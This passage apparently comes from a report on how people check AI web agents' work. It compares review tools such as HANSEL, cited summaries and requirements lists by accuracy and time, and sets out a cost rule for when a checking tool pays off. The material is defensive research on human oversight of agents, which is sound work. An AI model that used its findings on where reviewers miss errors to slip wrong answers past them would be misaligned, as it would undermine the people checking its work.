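### How long does it take to check an agent's work?

An agent's log can take a long time to read, and most of it doesn't help the rater. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled every step in 96 runs by web agents. An average run had about 12 steps, of which only three were needed to check the answer. The rest were mostly page loading, failed attempts and abandoned searches. The labelling took about 20 hours, or 12.5 minutes per run, which is too slow to repeat for every rating.

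Their tool, HANSEL, uses GPT-5.4 to make this selection. HANSEL then reopens the selected pages as the agent left them, with the same filters and search terms, and highlights the evidence. GPT-5.4 selected 86% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence, and 80% of the pages it selected were among those they had marked.

Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and a standard display with source links for four others. Both displays included the full log. Half of the agents' answers were wrong, and participants had up to five minutes to confirm or correct each one. They took an average of 130 seconds to submit a correct answer with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. With the standard display, people often repeated the agent's search in their own browser. With HANSEL, someone who saw that an agent had looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit could change the location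 on the spot.

Participants submitted correct answers in 82.1% of tasks with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .29). Their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. When the agent was wrong, they still failed to give the right answer about a third of the time. HANSEL probably saves time without reducing accuracy, but 14 people are too few to rule out a small loss. More confident raters may also check less carefully.

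*AgentGUI* (2026) also reports time savings of 59 and 74 seconds per question for two types of questions about an agent's run. Its eight participants looked up facts, such as which files the agent had produced, but did not have to judge whether the agent had succeeded.

Sometimes a slower display is the better choice. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge answers by a web agent based on GPT-4o, a model far weaker than those of late 2026. For each answer, participants saw one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a cited summary that linked statements to screenshots, or a requirements list that showed which conditions the answer met and what the agent had assumed.

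| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Correct verdicts on all answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements list | 65% | 100% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect differences in task difficulty. The times include thinking aloud and writing down reasons. The researchers also made the summaries by hand, and the table leaves out that work.

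If the figures held for other raters and tasks, extra raters would be a poor substitute for the requirements list. One person with the list reached 77% in 525 seconds. A majority of three people with the cited summary would reach 69%, even if their errors were independent, and the three would take 1,170 seconds in total. With the flowchart, one person recognised 39% of wrong answers, but a majority of three would recognise only 34%. People often accepted these answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable, and more people looking at the same steps would probably make the same mistake.

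Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster than with the agent's original display. Accuracy hardly changed, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

### Which items deserve a tool?

A tool pays for itself on an item if

gain in accuracy × cost of a wrong verdict > extra minutes × cost of a minute.

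The testing tool above adds five minutes, which costs 1.50 euros at 30 cents a minute. If it raises accuracy by 20 percentage points, it is worth using when a wrong verdict costs more than 7.50 euros; if it raises accuracy by only two points, that threshold rises to 75 euros. The tool should also improve accuracy more than spending the same money on extra raters would.

This suggests using tools where reading is unreliable, the check is quick and an error would be serious. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) gives the example of an agent that accepted a fictional place in a CV as a real European location. A rater who only checks that the agent completed each step will miss this, but a quick search for the place name should reveal it.

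The first two conditions can be compared with the results of earlier experiments.

| Tool | Without the tool | Extra time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving two tests in TiCoder | 40% of verdicts correct | None | 84% correct |
| Evidence for DeepMind's second-wave raters | 67% correct on hard sentences | Some | 73% correct |
| Evidence for the more practised final-wave raters | 74% correct on hard sentences | Some | No clear gain |
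| Ordinary checklist for code review | Over 90% of defects missed | About a minute | No clear gain |
| EvoSuite's generated tests | Most planted bugs missed | None overall, but less time for other testing | No clear gain |
| Searching for popular false news | Some people believed it | A search | More people believed it |

The two results for evidence fit the rule, since evidence helped less once raters had become better without it. TiCoder fits too. But under the rule, the code review checklist should have been worth using, because reviewers missed most defects and the checklist took almost no effort, yet it brought no clear gain. Searching for news stories should also have been worthwhile under the rule. Both checks took little effort but did not reliably show people what was wrong.

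The rule should therefore also require that the rater can recognise an error from what the tool shows. Raters can usually recognise a wrong output for a simple input, but they may not see what is wrong with a suspicious line in an unfamiliar program. This would also explain why Tarantula's list helped strong students with Tetris but made no clear difference on the harder bug. None of these experiments measured the harm from a wrong verdict, so only arithmetic supports the part of the rule about harmful errors.

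A developer also has to know in advance where reading is unreliable, and raters' doubts predict this poorly. One solution is to have raters judge a random sample by reading, then judge the same items again with the tool, and to check every changed verdict. If running the code corrects 15 of 50 verdicts on programs that calculate prices but only one of 50 on programs that display a page, accuracy rises by 30 and 2 percentage points respectively. With the costs above, the tool is worth using on the price programs if a wrong verdict costs more than 5 euros, and on the display programs only if it costs more than 75 euros.
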